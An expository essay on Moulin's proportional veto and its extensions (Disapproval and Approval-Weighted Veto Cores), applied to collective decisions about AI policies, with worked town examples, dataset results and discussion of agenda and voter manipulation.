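In that example, the 20 objectors can stop the rule only if somebody decides beforehand to count them as a group. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a kind of veto that doesn't need this step. Any set of voters who agree closely enough can rule out some options, and a larger set can rule out more. This proportional veto gives minorities more power than majority rule does. It also always leaves at least one option, while giving every individual a veto often leaves none.

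### A veto that grows with the group

In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) give an example with 100 people and three options that fits the town's dispute about reporting. Suppose 60 residents rank having the AI report every broken rule first, only serious threats second, and nothing third. The other 40 rank only serious threats first, nothing second, and every broken rule third. Majority rule gives the 60 their first choice. Under Moulin's rule, 40% of the voters can block one of three options, so the 40 block reporting every broken rule. All 100 residents prefer reporting serious threats to reporting nothing, so together they block reporting nothing. That leaves reporting only serious threats, the same result as Scanlon's test. If there were 33 objectors instead of 40, they couldn't block anything, and the other 67 would get their first choice.

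A group blocks an option if the share of options that all its members prefer to it is larger than the share of voters outside the group. The 40 residents therefore have to agree that more than 60% of the options are better, and two out of three (67%) is enough. The options that no group can block make up the *proportional veto core*.

Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option. A procedure that Dennis Mueller published in 1978 helps to explain why. Each voter proposes an option, and the status quo is added to the list, so there is one more option than there are voters. The voters then take turns striking off the remaining option they like least, which leaves one survivor. Three voters could block the survivor if they all preferred every other option to it, except two. But none of them would have struck off an option they preferred to the survivor while the survivor was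 still on the list. Their three strikes would therefore have removed those two options and then the survivor itself, so it couldn't have survived.

Moulin also showed that if groups had more blocking power than this, every option could be blocked. For example, if any half of the voters could block 60% of the options, two halves with opposite tastes could block all of them.

To block an option, the members of a group also have to agree on which options are better than it, though not on the order of those options. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) show why in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, using an example where one voter ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each can block her last choice. If they could also block B together because each likes something better, no option would be left.

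### From votes to an AI's policy

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the proportional veto to AI systems that serve several people with different goals. A policy here means what the AI does in every situation it might meet. If each person scored the possible results and the scores were added up, someone who doubled all her scores would gain influence even though her preferences hadn't changed.

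They used rankings instead, measuring each policy by the share of all possible policies that a person likes less. Nobody could list all the policies, so they represented each as a point in a geometric shape. The point's coordinates record how often the AI would be in each situation and take each action there. A share of the policies is then a share of the shape's volume. As in Mueller's procedure, *n* people take turns, and each cuts off the part she likes least, up to about 1/*n* of the whole. The computer then picks the policy with the highest total score from what remains.

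Their simulation compared other rules and did not test the veto. An AI could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and the people it served cared about different ones. Maximizing the sum of their scores produced the highest total by almost ignoring one person. A rule that made everyone's ranking of the policy as high as possible gave much more equal results. When five people each cared about one warehouse, the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.02 under this rule and 0.44 under the sum rule.

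Alamdari and colleagues also proved that some policy always ranks above about 37% of all policies for every person, however many people there are. Moulin's rule lets each of 100 people block only about 1%, because it allows for any preferences at all. The guarantee is stronger here because, in this model, a person's score for a blend of two policies always lies between her scores for the two, so an average of all the policies can't be near the bottom for anyone. Ruth may not find that very comforting, since most possible policies are absurd, such as reporting residents at random, and she could prefer a policy to 37% of them and still hate it.

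### Asking what people accept

A ranking doesn't show which options a person finds acceptable. In another example from Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, three voters each accept a different two of the options B, C and D, and nobody accepts A. If each voter ranks A third, after the two options she accepts, each blocks a different last choice and only A is left.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, published in September 2026, Chris Dong, Sonja Kraiczy and colleagues therefore ask each voter how much she values each option and which options she accepts. The result is a list of permitted options, which may include all of them or none, and the choice from that list is made later. In one of their examples, the operators of an automated energy grid have to decide which actions the system may take without human approval.

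They give three reasons for leaving an option off the list. The first is weak support, meaning too few people accept the option. A town could, for example, permit only options that at least half its residents accept. This rule is easy to apply because each option is judged separately. But the count is the same whether 30 people have mild, unrelated objections to an option or all 30 consider it one of the worst possible.

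An option may also harm a minority disproportionately, so Dong and colleagues adapt Moulin's rule into what they call the Disapproval Veto Core. A group blocks an option if every member disapproves of it and they all prefer more than a 1 − (group size / number of voters) share of the options to it. The town can name the group responsible for each exclusion. Dong and colleagues also proved that any rule that identifies the responsible groups, and meets four fairly modest conditions, must exclude every option the Disapproval Veto Core excludes.

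Their last reason is that a clearly better rule exists. If there is at least one option that everyone accepts, society should drop every option that somebody rejects. Otherwise, the rule compares options in pairs. A voter counts in favour of X over Y if she accepts X and rejects Y, or rejects both but likes X more. An option stays if a chain of wins and ties leads from it to every other option.

This reason makes sense for a shared decision, but the test is too strict for options people can choose separately. If all 100 residents accept a plain-spoken AI and 99 accept a jokey one, the test would ban the jokey one. That ban is unnecessary because the remaining resident can keep the plain setting.

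### What one voter can block

Suppose 10 voters are considering 10 options. Three like-minded voters make up 30% of the electorate, so to block an option they must all prefer more than 70% of the options to it, which means at least eight. They can therefore block only their two worst options. A single voter can't block anything, because she would have to prefer more than nine options to her worst, and there are only nine others.

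With *n* voters and *m* options, a lone voter prefers *m* − 1 options to her worst. She can block that option only if (*m* − 1)/*m* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is true only when there are more options than voters. A group needs more than *n*/*m* members to block even one option. If the town has five options for the grid, Ruth needs at least 20 allies who also rank the unattended grid last. In a vote among eight billion people on 1,000 options, she would need about eight million.

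On a yes-or-no question, a group needs more than half the votes to block either answer, so the proportional veto is the same as majority rule. It helps minorities only when there are at least three options, and small minorities only when there are many options.

Mueller's procedure lets every voter strike out an option because there is always one more option than there are voters. A lone voter can also always block something when an AI's possible policies form a continuous range, as in Alamdari's model. But among eight billion people, she can block only the eight-billionth of the range that she likes least. SPADI, by contrast, is meant to give real weight to her preferences about herself, however many other people there are.

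### A budget for vetoes

Dong and colleagues also describe the Disapproval Veto Core as a game in which voters buy exclusions. Voters get equal budgets, which together fall just short of the price of excluding every option. With 10 voters and 10 options, each voter's budget is slightly less than the price of excluding one option, so a lone voter can't exclude any and three voters together can exclude only two.

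Each voter judges a result by the worst option left on the list. An option fails if, whenever the voters' spending leaves it on the list, some group that rejects it could spend differently and guarantee every member a better worst option. The other voters can't prevent this, because no one can use their spending to put an option back on the list.

An easy way to strengthen the veto is to give everyone in the game more money. If budgets double, a majority can always block an option it rejects, but the power of every small group doubles too. The researchers prefer the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the number of voters. An option nobody accepts is blocked automatically.

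The next table shows how many options a group of like-minded voters can block when there are 10 voters and 10 options and everyone outside the group accepts every option.

| Like-minded voters | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The approval-weighted version treats very small groups much as Moulin did and gives groups close to a majority almost twice as much power. In larger electorates the pattern is smoother, because a group of *s* voters can block a share of the options just under *s*/(*n* − *s*). A lone voter can also block her worst option slightly more easily, because the number of options only has to exceed the number of people who accept that one. If 60 of the 100 residents accept the unattended grid, Ruth could block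 it alone by ranking it last among 61 options, which is still far more than a town would normally consider.

Approval weighting also fixes a fault that lets a blocked option return to the list when people who also reject it join the vote. Suppose three of 10 voters have blocked their two worst options, and five newcomers arrive who reject one of those two but agree with the three about little else. The three are now only a fifth of the electorate and can block just one option, so the one the newcomers reject can return. The researchers tested the doubled-budget version for this fault and found it in 56 of 60 cases about kidney allocation and 31 of 319 about AI ethics. It can't happen under the approval-weighted rule, because newcomers who reject an option don't add to the number who accept it.

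### Testing the rules on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tried these rules on five datasets. The most relevant is OpenAI's CoVal data, in which people ranked four answers to each prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The researchers counted every answer a person didn't flag as acceptable to that person, and dropped prompts where nobody flagged anything, which left 319 prompts.

| Result on the AI-ethics prompts | Majority threshold | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Approval-weighted, then "clearly better" test |
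|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the rule permitted an answer that fewer than half accepted | 0 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts where it permitted an answer that a minority could block under the Disapproval Veto Core | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts where it permitted a contested answer although everyone accepted another (out of 175) | 150 | 154 | 132 | 0 |
| Typical (median) support for the least accepted answer it permitted | 69% | 71% | 80% | 100% |

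The zeros follow from the rules' definitions, so the other figures are more informative. The 50 prompts in the second row are the best evidence that majorities overlook minorities in real disagreements about AI. With four answers, a group needs more than a quarter of the voters to block an answer. In these 50 prompts, nearly one in six of the total, at least half the people accepted an answer that more than a quarter rejected and ranked below the other three. The researchers had first adjusted rankings that conflicted with the flags.

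However, flagging was optional and many people probably didn't bother, so the true number of objections could be higher. Simmons would hardly count their silence as consent, since nobody had told them that leaving an answer unflagged meant agreeing to permit it.

The results from the other datasets are more mixed. Because the Disapproval Veto Core has no minimum level of support, in all nine surveys about political elections it permitted an option that fewer than half the voters accepted. In a typical one of those surveys, only 4% of voters accepted the least popular candidate it permitted. It also permitted such an option in all 60 kidney cases and in all 60 cases from the Moral Machine, a project that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare.

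In 37 of the kidney cases and 115 of 600 computer-generated elections, a majority threshold permitted options that a minority could have blocked. This never happened in the nine political surveys or the Moral Machine cases. The risk of a majority overriding a united minority therefore seems to be real but dependent on the subject.

The AI-ethics and political data also deserve more weight than the kidney and Moral Machine data. For the kidney and Moral Machine cases, the researchers generated 100 random options and used each voter's estimated priorities to infer which ones she would accept. The Moral Machine "voters" were 137 countries, not individuals.

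### Who writes the list

Under all these rules, a group's power to block an option depends on the share of the options it prefers to that one, so whoever lists the options can change the result. Suppose 25 of the town's 100 residents reject the unattended grid and rank it last. With four options, they can't block it, because they prefer exactly 75% of the options to it and need more than that. If somebody adds a fifth option that they also prefer to the grid, the share rises to 80% and they can block it.

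An official who wanted the unattended grid could also split it into three versions, with the AI in sole charge at night, at weekends or all the time. The list would then have seven options, and the 25 could block only the version they liked least. Or he could add five absurd proposals, such as cutting off the power on alternate days. The 25 would rank all five below the unattended grid, so they would have no blocking power left for it.

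*k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) defines a version that weights each option by how often it appears among voters' top few choices, so an absurd proposal that nobody ranks highly has no weight and can't use up anyone's veto. But if only first choices count, popular options get most of the weight and minorities lose their protection. In the dispute about reporting, the 40 objectors can block reports of everything if the top two choices count, but not if only first choices do.

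Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, consider the same problem when an AI writes the options. The Habermas machine, a 2024 system, drafts statements a divided group might agree on and picks one by a majoritarian voting rule designed to ignore duplicates. Suppose a model produces 99 interchangeable neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting one, it wins, because the 99 neutral ones count as a single option. Under a proportional veto that weights statements by how often the model produces them, any group larger than 1% of the voters can block the insulting summary if all its members prefer the neutral ones.

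In this example, the duplicates show that the insult is a fringe view. In their survey of alignment, Halpern and colleagues regard duplicates as a fault, because the number of paraphrases a model produces may reflect how developers sampled it more than what people want. Both views are reasonable, but someone still has to decide what range of options is fair. Chooi and colleagues accept that the weighting must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest picking a voter at random and having the model write from her point of view. That would work for statements of opinion, but a town can't generate plans for a power grid as freely.

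They also tested whether a language model could find common ground by itself. Another model played 100 invented people and ranked 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each statement's score was the spare blocking power of the group best placed to object, or zero if no group could block it, so lower was better. For a mixed population on abortion, a statement the model wrote knowing only the topic scored about 1 percentage point on average, and a veto-based rule scored 0.1. When all the voters were conservatives, the model's score rose to 28 points and the veto-based rule stayed at 0.1. With descriptions of some of the voters, the model still scored 11. The model's compromises seem to suit the general public, so a town with unusual views should let its residents vote.

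The town might also need to choose several things at once, such as ten principles for its AI from a list of 100. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the proportional veto to such choices.

### Reasons to object too much

Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest and leave open how their rules would work if they weren't. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, accepting an option only stops a voter from helping to block it, so she loses nothing by marking every option unacceptable. If everyone did this, the rule would become Moulin's original one, and voters' statements about acceptability would have no effect.

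Exaggeration is more dangerous under the approval-weighted rule because it also increases other people's blocking power. Suppose three of 10 voters reject an option and prefer the same five options to it, while the other seven accept it. The three have a strength of 3/7, or 43%, and need more than 50%, so the option is not blocked. If two of the seven prefer something else and falsely mark this option unacceptable, the strength of the three rises to 3/5, or 60%, and the option is blocked. If all 10 voters marked everything unacceptable, the rule would permit nothing.

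Voters can also misreport their rankings. Ianovski and Kondratev showed that, under Moulin's rule, if a false ranking would improve a voter's worst remaining option, a computer can quickly find one. The voter would need to know how everyone else was voting, which is unlikely in a secret ballot of thousands but quite possible on a small panel. A campaign group could also tell its members to submit identical rankings, since voters who agree do better under the rule.

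*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that people have no reason to lie when a system divides an AI's behaviour into separate yes-or-no choices and holds a vote on each, assuming that a person's welfare is a simple sum over the choices. The proof covers any voting rule under which extra support never hurts an answer, so the town could require 75 votes out of 100 to let the AI act alone. Any 26 residents could then block this, even if they disagreed about the alternatives. This rule is simpler than a proportional veto and harder to manipulate, but it protects whichever answer the town has chosen as the default.

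### When the list is empty

Moulin's rule and the Disapproval Veto Core always leave at least one option, but it can be one that nobody accepts. Suppose 10 residents consider 11 options. Each resident ranks a different one of the first 10 last, rejects it, and accepts the other nine. Nobody accepts the eleventh, which everyone ranks second to last. Each resident can block her own worst option, so the Disapproval Veto Core permits only the eleventh. The approval-weighted rule removes the eleventh too and permits nothing, although nine of the 10 residents accept each of the first 10 options.

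Dong and colleagues discuss a general case of this kind, and say that a society wanting less protection for minorities could reasonably permit all the options that only one person rejects. Under the approval-weighted rule, the problem arises even without the eleventh option. Each resident can still block her worst option among the first 10, because 1/9 is more than 1/10. Dong and colleagues' counts of violations on the five datasets don't treat an empty list as a failure, which makes rules that exclude a lot look better.

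An empty list is sensible for some decisions. A chatbot can decline to answer a delicate prompt if no answer is acceptable, but the town's grid has to run somehow. Suppose 60 residents accept only an unattended grid and 40 accept only one with an operator on watch. Under the approval-weighted rule, the 40 can block the first option, since 40/60 is more than a half, and the 60 can block the second. Neither option is then permitted, so the town needs a fallback that it chose before the vote. If the fallback is to keep the operator, Ruth's 40 allies get what they want. If it is to leave the AI in charge, they get the unattended grid despite their veto.
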